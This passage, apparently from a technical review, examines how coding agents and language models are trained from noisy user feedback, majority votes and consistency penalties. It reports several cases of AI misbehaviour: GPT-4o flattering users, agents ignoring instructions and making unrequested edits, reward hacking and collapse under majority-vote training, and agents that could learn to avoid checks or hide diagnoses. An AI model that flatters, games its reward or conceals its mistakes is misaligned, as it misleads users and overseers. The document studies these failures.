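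But most of the pushback does not seem to come from users changing their minds. Baumann and colleagues had another model describe the user's dominant behaviour in each session. It classed users as mind changers in 4.6 per cent of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0 per cent of the others. Experts who kept the same goal and repeatedly corrected the details were far more common. But a single label for a whole session can miss one change of mind.

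The labels are unreliable. On the 100 hand-labelled messages, Qwen3.5-9B chose the right label 67 times and correctly identified whether a message was pushback 79 times. If it mislabels pushback and ordinary messages at the same rate, the true rate of pushback is about 43 per cent, close to the reported 45.7 per cent. But about a quarter of the messages it labels as pushback would then be ordinary ones (0.21 × 0.57 ÷ 0.457 ≈ 0.26). These errors matter much more when a trainer turns each label into a reward than when the labels are only averaged.

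*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) looks for agents' errors directly in 20,574 sessions, some of them from SWE-chat. It counts only cases of misalignment supported by evidence in the conversation, and finds 16,118, fewer than one per session. Human reviewers put the precision at 93 per cent. A SWE-chat session contains about 13 user messages on average, so if every pushback marked a separate error, there would be nearly six errors per session. The two counts are not directly comparable, since a user may need several messages to get one error fixed.

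In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta (2026) found misbehaviour such as ignored instructions, unrequested edits and repeated tool failures in 29.2 per cent of about 42,800 agent runs. They also provide evidence that many human interventions respond to real faults. In a 15-day live experiment, a monitor detected misbehaviour and sent the agent guidance in half the traffic. Engineers in that half intervened significantly less often per session, as expected if misbehaviour had caused some of their interventions.

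### Frequent pushback in sessions that mostly succeed

Baumann and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5 per cent of sessions scored 50 or more, even though users objected in nearly every other turn. The two figures measure different things, since a user may object six times in a session that ends with working code. An objection to one turn is therefore weak evidence that the whole session failed, and a trainer who penalised the whole session for it would discourage a lot of useful work.

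The objections may have been justified despite the contrast, since the agent could have been wrong six times and fixed the problem each time with the user's help. The ratings don't establish who was right either, because the rater looked for signs of approval and frustration in the same messages.

A score of 50 is also a low standard, since the rubric gives 50 to 69 to sessions that made meaningful progress but left a significant part unfinished or a known defect in place. The worst sessions may be missing from the data, because a developer who abandons the agent's work entirely never commits the log. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all sessions were abandoned this way and counted as zero, the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

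Developers also react to an agent's work by keeping or deleting its code. Of all the code the agents produced, 59.4 per cent survived into commits. Developers deleted 29.8 per cent, and the agents had rewritten most of the remainder. In 92 of 100 deletions checked manually, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form, so most deletions were rejections rather than code moved elsewhere.

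Keeping an agent's code is weaker evidence that the code is right. When the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code, 65.0 per cent of its output survived, compared with 55.9 per cent when a person and the agent shared the writing. Yet a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 0.15 when the writing was shared. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate may reflect less scrutiny.

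These results describe only early adopters who work on public projects and agreed to share their logs. About 16 per cent of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The numbers also change as the dataset grows. In the first release, in April 2026, 44.3 per cent of agent code reached a commit.

### How far one reaction should change a belief

If a trainer knows how reliable a person's feedback is, it can calculate how much to believe it. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues gave a formula for this in *Policy Shaping* (2013). Earlier methods turned "right" and "wrong" into rewards of +1 and −1. Griffith and colleagues instead treated each label as evidence about whether the action was the best one in that situation:

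probability that the action is right = C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

C is the probability that a label is correct, and Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. With a reliability of 0.8 and two net approvals, the result is:

0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.94

One approval gives 0.80, and one approval with one objection gives 0.50. If C is 0.55, two net approvals give only 0.60. If C is 0.5, feedback has no effect.

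The formula starts from even odds of success, which is too high for an agent that usually fails. At a reliability of 0.8, each approval multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so two approvals multiply them by 16. If the agent gets a task right only one time in twenty, two approvals raise the odds from 1:19 to 16:19, which is a probability of about 46 per cent. Starting from even odds would give 94 per cent.

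The multiplication is valid only if the two labels err independently. Suppose the booking user approves the edit twice after looking at the same outdated page. The second approval adds no information, so the probability stays at 0.80. If the second label simply repeats the first half the time and is independent otherwise, the answer lies in between:

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.72 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.86

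The mistake grows with the amount of feedback. Ten independent approvals would raise the odds to about a million to one. The trainer would be just as certain if all ten shared a bias, even though they would then be no better evidence than a single approval.

Griffith and colleagues also assume that the person knows the right action and that errors arise only in communication, like a slip on the keyboard, which rules out a user who is mistaken. They tested the method on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher whose errors were random. The table shows the gain over an agent that learned without a teacher, where 1 is the best possible score and a negative figure means the teacher made learning worse.

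| Teacher | Game | Feedback as evidence | Feedback as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always correctly | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Labels every action, 55 per cent correctly | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Labels a tenth of the actions, always correctly | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Labels half the actions, 80 per cent correctly | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.17 |
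| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Treating feedback as evidence scored higher in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, and in Frogger with the 55-per-cent teacher, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. A teacher who was barely better than chance was no real help to the agent, even when labelling every action, but in Pac-Man the labels did much more harm as rewards than as evidence. A teacher who rarely gave feedback but was always right helped in both games.

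Silence leaves Δ unchanged, and *Policy Shaping* treats it as no evidence either way. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about positive signals such as copying a reply. A person copies a reply only if they like it and take the trouble to respond. If a user likes 70 per cent of replies and copies a fifth of those, they copy 14 per cent of all replies. They also like about two thirds of the remaining 86 per cent (56 ÷ 86). A trainer who counted every uncopied reply as a failure would mostly be penalising replies the user liked.

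### Training on what users say

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested how much a model can learn from real feedback. They used two collections of conversations: LMSYS, where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, where people use one for everyday tasks. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, and little of it was positive.

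They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in four ways. One used only whether feedback was positive or negative, making praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. For the other three, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new answers for the small models to imitate. The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions. WildBench has longer, more detailed requests and uses a different scale.

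| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Sign of the feedback only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to randomly chosen requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

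Training on answers that took the complaint into account produced the best scores on MT-Bench. On WildBench it produced worse scores than training on answers written without the complaint, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Training on randomly chosen requests, with no user feedback, gave the best WildBench results. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

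Some of the noise came from errors in detecting feedback rather than from the users. In the fully labelled conversations, the model that Liu and colleagues used to detect feedback found only 36 per cent of it, and 39 per cent of what it flagged was not feedback. A more accurate model might have produced better training data. Hostile users can also deliberately give false feedback.

### Approval that pulled GPT-4o towards flattery

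Feedback can mislead even when the trainer reads it correctly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It still considers the buttons useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

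OpenAI approved the update because of the same preference. In a trial before the release, a small group of users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users. It completed the release on 25 April and began a full rollback three days later.

The independence assumption rules out this kind of shared bias. If thousands of people enjoy being agreed with, their judgements are not independent. The bias also resembles the exploitable false positives in faulty tests, because a model can be agreeable in almost any conversation. Changed requirements are less dangerous in this respect, because a user who changes one may object to good and bad work alike, which slows learning but doesn't teach the agent a general trick.

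The size of the thumbs signal's effect is unknown because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI reports no comparison with a version trained without the signal. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

### Filtering by user and context

Supporters of corrections accept that some feedback misleads and propose filtering what the model learns from. One filter separates general faults from personal wishes. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only later says that it should be vegan. This helps the model serve that user, but the model should not learn from it that all pasta must be vegan. They used a language model to classify whether each piece of real negative feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same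 question. It classified only 47.9 per cent as applying to everyone, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1 per cent of a sample of its decisions. The remaining feedback could still go into rules for the individual user, as in *TellOnce*.

A filter can also weigh feedback by who gave it, using Griffith and colleagues' formula with a separate reliability for each person. SWE-chat offers some support for this, as Baumann and colleagues found that a developer's most common type of behaviour matched 74.5 per cent of their sessions on average. Someone who often changes goals may therefore be partly predictable, but a fixed reliability would still be wrong for many of their sessions.

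Many people thank an assistant even when its attempt failed, so politeness calls for another kind of filter. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a small model learns from such reactions. Each simulated day, the model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night, the trainer fine-tuned the model on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp did 127 runs, each lasting between two weeks and a year.

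In some of these runs, the judge was a separate, frozen model that was given the request and the user's reaction but not the agent's work. It could accept an attempt, reject it or abstain, and it abstained when the user was silent. One version accepted failed purchases on WebShop when the user politely said thanks, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and four of its five runs stayed close for two weeks to a model trained on true outcomes.

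By day 60, performance had fallen to the level of a model that judged its own work. The accepted attempts were still mostly successes, but strict filtering had left few examples to learn from. Precision still mattered over shorter periods. Across 97 two-week runs on WebShop, final results tended to be worse when a larger share of the training examples were failures (rank correlation −0.81).

Filters can also fail on unfamiliar tasks. Kongsilp retrained the earlier version of the judge nine times, leaving out one type of task each time. The retrained versions accepted between 0.5 and 8.1 per cent of negative reactions to the missing type, against a target of 3 per cent, and the worst result was for booking and ordering.

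### Using what the correction says

A trainer can learn from the content of a correction, not only from whether the feedback was positive or negative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the content helps. They planted errors in good answers to coding, maths and logic questions, and asked a large and a small model to improve the answers with varying amounts of feedback. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each model fixed the error.

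| Feedback | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

For both models, the full correction helped about three times as much as the bare statement that something was wrong. On feedback from real conversations, the full message raised the success rate from 70 to 89 per cent for the large model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the small one.

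The real-conversation results are less certain. A judge model counted an answer as fixed if it did what the user had asked, so obeying a mistaken user counted as success. Its verdicts also agreed only weakly with those of human reviewers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The planted errors avoid the first problem because the right correction is known.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that automatic judges hide the value of feedback. They took the real conversations where the answer written with feedback fixed the problem and the answer written without it did not, and had a strong language model compare the two. The judge chose the fixed answer in only 34 per cent of the large model's cases and 54 per cent of the small model's. Liu and colleagues also relied on automatic judges, so a similar bias could explain part of their disappointing results. But Don-Yehiya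 and colleagues revised individual answers and did not train a model, so they did not test whether this bias explains the drop on WildBench.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues did train on the content of users' replies, using 14,000 real WildChat conversations. Their method works like OpenClaw-RL's directive hints, but it shows the model the user's whole next message instead of an extracted hint.

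If a user writes "I said YES or NO only" after a long answer, the words of the explanation become less likely, but the "YES" does not. No one has to label the message as praise or criticism. Kleine Buening and colleagues also report that the signal is robust to messages unrelated to the previous answer.

They tested four models. All four improved by 0.9 to 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares replies. On IFEval, which tests whether replies follow explicit instructions, the gains were 0.2 to 1.3 points. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, lost 1.2 points on a set of hard maths and coding questions. The method therefore got some benefit from unfiltered feedback, but the effect was mostly small.

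The content of a user's message alone does not show whether the agent made an error or the user changed their mind. If the user in the pasta example writes "make it vegan", the model will probably give the word "parmesan" a lower probability after that message. Training then discourages an ingredient that was fine when the model suggested it. The method also needs a filter for context.

### Waiting for the finished result

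People can judge finished work better than work in progress, as Jackson and colleagues argue, so a trainer can also wait until the work is done before asking for their judgment. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the GPT-4o update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but it gave no results.

The commit is a natural point at which to score a coding agent. By then, the user and agent may have cleared up a misunderstanding from the middle of the session, and the trainer can see which lines the user kept. However, one late score covers many actions, as a final test result does. The higher rate of vulnerabilities in code written almost entirely by agents also suggests that people commit work they have not examined closely.

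Waiting helps only if the user eventually sees the outcome. Kongsilp's simulated shoppers on WebShop knew what the agent had bought. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to change. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In the booking episode, the user's verdict would be better evidence after they opened the form and entered 03/04/2026 than after they read the agent's report.

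## Whether agreement shows that an answer is right

Agreement between an agent's attempts does not prove that an answer is right, because every attempt may contain the same mistake. A contradiction does prove that at least one attempt is wrong. Researchers who train on majority votes accept this, but they disagree with their critics about how often attempts agree on a wrong answer in practice, and about whether the resulting damage spreads or cancels out.

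Sixteen attempts by one agent all come from the same weights, so whatever misled one attempt has probably misled others. The attempts are therefore not independent evidence, and neither are approvals from users who share a bias.

### Nine wrong answers against seven right ones

Suppose an agent makes sixteen attempts to say which weekday a booking for 03/04/2026 falls on. Seven attempts read the date as 3 April and answer Friday, which is right. Nine read it as 4 March and answer Wednesday. The majority-vote reward gives 1 to each Wednesday and 0 to each Friday, and GRPO turns these rewards into advantages:

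| Answer | Attempts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday (wrong) | 9 | +0.88 | −0.88 |
| Friday (right) | 7 | −1.13 | +1.13 |

Training strengthens the wrong answer and weakens the right one because all sixteen rewards are wrong. J is therefore −1, and the update is the exact reverse of what the true answer would give.

The result of the vote depends on how the mistakes are spread as well as on how many there are. If the nine wrong attempts had split evenly among three other days, the agent would still have been right 44 per cent of the time, but Friday would have won by seven votes to three and all sixteen rewards would have been correct.

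Sampling more attempts makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong when each attempt is more likely than not to make the same mistake. If each attempt has a 9 in 16 chance of wrongly answering Wednesday and otherwise answers Friday, Wednesday wins the vote about 69 per cent of the time with 16 attempts, 84 per cent with 64 and 98 per cent with 256, counting a tie as half a win.

### How the leading answer takes over

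The update also makes Wednesday more likely to win the next vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, the paper that introduced the CoVo reward, argues that training on the majority answer therefore pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

The simplest case shows why. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, considers a question with two possible answers and a vote among three attempts. If the model gives one of the answers with probability p, the average push towards that answer is:

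push = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it, whether or not the answer is right. At p = 9/16 the push is 0.031. It grows as p rises, peaks at 0.096 when p is about 0.79, and then shrinks toward zero as p approaches one. This version uses a simpler method than GRPO, but with three attempts GRPO only multiplies the push by √2.

By the end of training, all the attempts give the same answer, so there are no contradictions left to find. If the most common answer was wrong to begin with, the agent still gives it, and comparing its attempts no longer reveals the error.

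### Why wrong votes can cancel out

The argument above treats each problem on its own, but a training step adds up the updates from a batch of hundreds of problems and applies the sum to one set of weights. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) bases the best defence of majority voting on this fact.

They measured how much a problem's own update contributes to the change in the model's answer to that problem. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, it contributed less than 1 per cent. Nearly all the change came from the other problems, so a wrong vote has little effect even on the model's answer to its own problem. In the first batch for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 of the problems they analysed. They estimate that the update from the whole batch still made a correct answer more likely on 82 per cent of these.

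This works only if the errors point in different directions. Errors in unrelated directions add up like the steps of a random walk, so four times as many errors produce a total only twice as large. The correct parts of the updates share a direction, and in large batches their total grows almost in proportion to the number of problems. Wilson and colleagues split the vote's update into a part along the correct update and a sideways part. If S is the size of the sideways part relative to the correct update, then:

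S² = ε × (e² ÷ g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)a] ÷ [1 + (B − 1)c]

Here B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share of them on which the vote is wrong. For one problem, e is the typical size of the sideways error and g is the typical size of the correct update. a is the average alignment between the errors of different problems, and c is the same measure for the correct updates. Alignment is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones.

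Suppose, for example, that the vote is wrong on 40 per cent of problems, e equals g, and c is 0.02, which is close to what the researchers measured on problems where the vote was right.

| Problems in the batch | S with unrelated errors (a = 0) | S with shared errors (a = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

Unrelated errors fade as the batch grows, however common they are. Shared errors leave a sideways part that no batch size removes.

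### Testing the cancellation

Wilson and colleagues computed a compressed gradient for every sampled answer on five Qwen and Llama models. From these gradients they could calculate the update that any reward would have produced on the same answers. They compared updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

Even two updates computed from true answers differ if they come from different problems. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine between two such updates was 0.606, and it was 0.600 when the researchers replaced one of them with an update computed from majority votes. After they corrected for the noise from using different samples of problems, the estimated cosine between majority-vote and true-answer updates was within 0.02 of 1 for every model.

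They then kept the number of errors fixed and changed only which rewards were wrong. On one model, they reversed the same share of correct rewards either at random or by a rule that selected the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true-answer update. Sampling error can raise this estimate slightly above 1.

| Rewards reversed (%) | At random | By length |
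|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Reversing 30 per cent of the rewards according to length would have made training move the model slightly away from the right answers. The same number of random errors left the direction of training unchanged. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5 per cent of the responses and had a cosine of 0.997, so its errors behaved like random ones. Egashira and colleagues found a similar contrast between random and systematic errors in checkers.

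Training on majority votes also corrected some votes on problems the model had not trained on. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, the original majority was wrong on 66. After 20 training steps, the majority was correct on 13 of these (20 per cent), compared with about 7 per cent expected from chance differences between two sets of samples. Only 3 of the 68 problems with an originally correct majority became wrong. If training merely made the model converge on its original most common answer to each problem, wrong majorities would not become correct this often.

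### Where the cancellation stops

The misread date would be harmless in a batch of unrelated problems. But if every task in the batch came from booking programs, the agent might read the month first in many of them, and these errors would point the same way. For this reason, Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions. Agents are at risk if they train on many tasks from a few repositories or use small batches. In three of the models, the shared part of the correct updates outweighed the problem-specific part only in batches of more than about 37 to 66 problems.

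The main comparison also leaves out some of the hardest problems. When all sixteen attempts are wrong, scoring against the true answer produces no update to compare with the vote's. Training on the vote can still reinforce one of the wrong answers. For Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues excluded 92 of 256 problems because the attempts were all right or all wrong. When they put these back, the estimated long-run direction hardly changed, but the sideways part of the batch's update grew from 43 to 75 per cent of the size of the correct update.

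Small errors can also build up over time. Across nine training steps, the errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so their total grew slightly faster than a random walk. Votes also have to be collected again as the model changes. The original model's votes were almost as accurate as those of the model after 20 steps, but using them on the later model's responses produced only 63 per cent of the correct part of the update, compared with 98 per cent for new votes.

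Training on true answers still produced a better model than training on votes. On MATH-500, 20 steps of training on votes raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 attempts from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5 per cent. Single attempts gained almost as much from votes as from true answers, 23.7 points compared with 26.2. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give on the first try the answer it would already have given by vote. Doubling the batch did not close the gap, so something other than sideways error within a step must cause it.

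### How a shared bias spreads

Longer training on votes often ends in collapse. The reward approaches its maximum while accuracy falls, and in extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every problem. The number of problems seems to matter. Ding, He and colleagues (2026) found that training was stable on 128 or fewer problems, while 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking.

The pull of each problem towards its own favourite can't explain this, because different problems have different favourites. Ding's explanation is that some parameters move all the answers at once, such as a general preference for one number or format. His model has N problems with two possible answers each. The model's lean towards answer A on a problem, measured in log-odds, has two parts:

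lean = part specific to the problem + λ × part shared by all problems

The number λ sets the strength of the shared part. If η is the learning rate, the lean on each problem changes at the rate:

change in lean = (η ÷ N) × push on this problem + ηλ² × average push over all problems

Adding problems slows learning in the part specific to each problem, because each of the N problems gets only 1/N of the training. The shared part does not slow down, because every problem updates it. If A is the favoured answer on half the problems and B on the other half, these updates cancel. A slight chance imbalance towards A moves every problem towards A. The imbalance grows while the favoured answers have probabilities below about 0.79, and shrinks above that. The outcome depends on whether the problems settle on their own answers before the shared part flips them.

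In Ding's simulations, the critical number of problems was roughly:

critical N = 2.64 ÷ (λ² × ln[largest push ÷ starting push])

With λ = 0.1 and favourites that start with a probability of 0.62, the starting push is 0.0576 and the largest is 0.0962, so the logarithm is 0.514 and the critical number is 2.64 ÷ (0.01 × 0.514) ≈ 514. The simulations with these settings gave 536. Above the threshold, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent. These figures are close to the range He and colleagues found only by coincidence, because Ding chose λ and did not measure it in a language model.

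### Removing the shared direction from a small network

Ding tested the explanation on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. Its task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. He trained it briefly with labels, then rewarded it for agreeing with the majority of three samples. In one setting, where it started at 82 per cent accuracy, none of six runs collapsed with 16 training problems, and all six did with 512 or more.

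Ding also built a version whose output reverses when the two halves of the input are swapped. A constant bias towards one answer cancels out in this network, which collapsed in none of 168 runs. When he put a strong shared bias back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that, in these networks, collapse onto a single answer needs a direction that moves all the answers together.

Ding's theory predicts the threshold less well in real networks than in simulations. Simulations set up with measurements taken from each network before training predicted the usual outcome in 71 per cent of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73 per cent. One network that should have been safe under the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, perhaps partly because networks have other shared directions. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

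In another experiment, he tried to prevent collapse onto a single answer by adding a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across the batch. A strong enough bonus prevented the collapse in all 24 runs, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had confidently sorted the problems into two even groups by a rule unrelated to the sums. A trainer who tracked only agreement on each problem and variety across problems would have missed the drop in accuracy.

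In Wilson and colleagues' account, shared weights let other problems correct a wrong vote, while in Ding's they let a small bias take over. Both can be true, because the outcome depends on whether the errors share a direction. Wilson and colleagues also trained for less time, with runs of 26 steps that used at most 6,656 of the 29,000 available problems, while Ding's networks went through their training problems 100 times. Even in Wilson and colleagues' short runs, the gap between vote reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points when training used votes, but stayed at 9 to 10 when it used true answers.

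### A second vote after unlearning

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, try to choose a better winner. They reason that a right answer should survive when the model loses confidence in its usual responses. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a problem 16 times.
2. The trainer makes a temporary copy of the model and takes one training step that lowers the probability of the tokens in those answers, especially the most confident ones.
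3. The copy answers the problem 16 more times.
4. The trainer scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its two shares, 2pq ÷ (p + q), where p is its share in the original vote and q its share in the copy's. The highest score wins.

An attempt scores 1 if it gives the winning answer, 0.5 if it gives a losing answer that was the favourite in the original vote, and 0 otherwise.

In the date example, suppose the copy answers Wednesday four times, Friday seven times and other days five times. Wednesday scores 2 × 0.5625 × 0.25 ÷ 0.8125 ≈ 0.35 and Friday, the right answer, wins with 0.44. If the copy instead answers Wednesday eight times and Friday five times, Wednesday wins by 0.53 to 0.36. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reinforce an error when both votes share a strong bias.

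### Training on the reasoning but not the answer

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change which tokens receive the vote reward, rather than which answer wins the vote. They argue that the easiest way for a model to raise this reward is to make a common final answer more likely, without improving the reasoning that leads to it. In their majority-vote runs, the probabilities of answer tokens moved away from the original model's much faster than those of reasoning tokens did, and the model eventually gave the same answer across whole batches.

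Their method therefore trains on everything in the response except the answer inside the final box. Training stayed stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, slowly got worse at half, and quickly collapsed at three quarters.

With masking alone, training would still reinforce the reasoning that reads the month first in the date example. The reward is the share of attempts that gave the same answer, so attempts that answered Wednesday get 9/16 and those that answered Friday get 7/16. GRPO converts these rewards to the same advantages as before, +0.88 and −1.13.

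The method also has the model read its own attempts in pairs and give a short final answer after each pair. These answers are added to the count and can change the result. Sixteen attempts make 240 ordered pairs, of which 126 contain one Wednesday and one Friday. If the model repeats the shared answer whenever a pair agrees, Friday overtakes Wednesday once the model chooses it in more than 79 of the 126 mixed pairs, or about 63 per cent. Correcting the result then depends on whether the model can recognise better reasoning when it sees both versions.

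### How much the repairs help

The table gives average scores across eight benchmarks for the two-stage vote and nine for masking, most of them in mathematics. The two methods' gains are not directly comparable because their benchmarks and training data differ.

| Repair | Model | Majority vote | With the repair | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage vote | Llama-3.2-3B | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
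| | Qwen3-4B | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |
| Masking | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

The two-stage vote contributed little. When Du and colleagues went back to choosing the winner by the original vote but kept everything else, Qwen3-8B's average on five benchmarks fell only from 56.3 to 56.0. The average fell to 53.4 when they always trained on the copy's attempts as well as the original model's. The full method adds the copy's attempts only when the winning answers in recent votes have received more than half the votes, and this rule accounts for far more of the gain than the second vote.

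There is better evidence that masking protects against collapse. Without it, the average fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points and the collapse returned. In runs of ten passes, the model trained by majority voting ended with accuracy near zero, while the model trained with masking stayed close to one trained on true answers. The table understates this difference because Ye and colleagues scored each collapsing method at its best point on a labelled validation set, and a trainer with no labels would not know when to stop.

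The researchers also trained the models on the test questions, without the answers. Masking then beat majority voting by 4.2 points on Qwen3-1.7B, 4.0 on Llama-3.2-3B and 1.4 on Qwen2.5-7B. Sampling 64 attempts per problem instead of using the paired comparisons took 3.6 times as long and scored lower. This fits the earlier calculation that a larger vote can make a shared error more certain.

Neither repair adds outside evidence that the winning answer is right, as a formal proof would. Masking also needs a clear boundary between reasoning and answer. A mathematics response gives its answer in a box at the end, but a coding agent's answer is a patch spread over many edits. Masking all those edits would leave out much of the behaviour the trainer wants to improve.

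### Turns that fit and turns that are correct

Within a single episode, agreement means that each turn fits the ones before it. A method called PAIR separates turns that fit the preceding conversation from turns that are correct. In the booking episode, suppose the agent has announced that the bug is in the shared function and has edited it. Its next turn could be any of these:

| Next turn | Fits what came before? | Correct? |
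|---|---|---|
| "I'll test the form with 03/04/2026" | Yes | Yes |
| "I'll adapt the other modules to the new shared function" | Yes | No |
| "The fault is in the form's own function, so I'll undo my edit" | No | Yes |
| "I'll delete the form's date field" | No | No |

A score for fit would favour the second turn over the third. The second turn carries the mistaken diagnosis into more of the program, and every step that builds on that diagnosis will also fit, so an agent can become more consistent while doing more damage.

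### The cost of correcting oneself

An agent that has made a false statement can correct it only by contradicting itself. For example, if it says that a bug is in the shared function and later says that it isn't, the record contains both a claim and its denial. The agent could have avoided the contradiction by being right at the start or by saying nothing about the cause, but after the false statement it can avoid one only by sticking to the mistake.

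A penalty on contradictions therefore also penalizes an agent for correcting its own mistakes. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the booking task. Each attempt earns 1 if it passes the tests, and the trainer subtracts 0.5 if the agent contradicts an earlier statement. The tests are weak enough to pass some wrong edits.

| What the agent did | Attempts | Advantage from tests only | Advantage with the penalty |
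|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right function at once | 1 | +0.58 | +1.12 |
| Chose the wrong one, then repaired the mistake | 3 | +0.58 | −0.16 |
| Kept the wrong edit and passed | 2 | +0.58 | +1.12 |
| Kept the wrong edit and failed | 2 | −1.73 | −1.44 |

With the penalty, training discourages successful repairs and gives undetected errors as much credit as the attempt that was right from the start. Cutting the penalty to 0.1 would bring the repairs back to +0.45, still below the undetected errors at +0.70. The agent could also learn to avoid checks that might prove it wrong, or to stop stating a diagnosis, which would make its work harder for users to follow.

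A narrower penalty could let an agent correct its mistakes without losing points. In *IACM-RL*, the agent's summary marks a replaced value as out of date, and the agent loses points for going back to it. A trainer could treat diagnoses the same way. After withdrawing its claim about the shared function, the agent would lose points only if it acted on the claim again without new evidence. But an agent can also withdraw a correct diagnosis, and the conversation alone may not show which of its two claims was true. To find out, the trainer would have to enter 03/04/2026 in the form and see which date the program stores.

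## Which signal should prevail when they disagree

In the booking episode, the tests passed, the user objected and the log contradicted the agent's report. A trainer has to turn such results into one reward. It can add the signals, so that a good result on one offsets a bad result on another. It can require every signal to be good and withhold the reward if any is bad. Or it can use one signal to decide whether to trust the others. If a pass counts as 1 and an objection as −1, the disputed edit gets 0 if the trainer adds the two signals, 0 if it requires both to be good, and 1 if it trusts the tests over the objection.

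### Adding the signals

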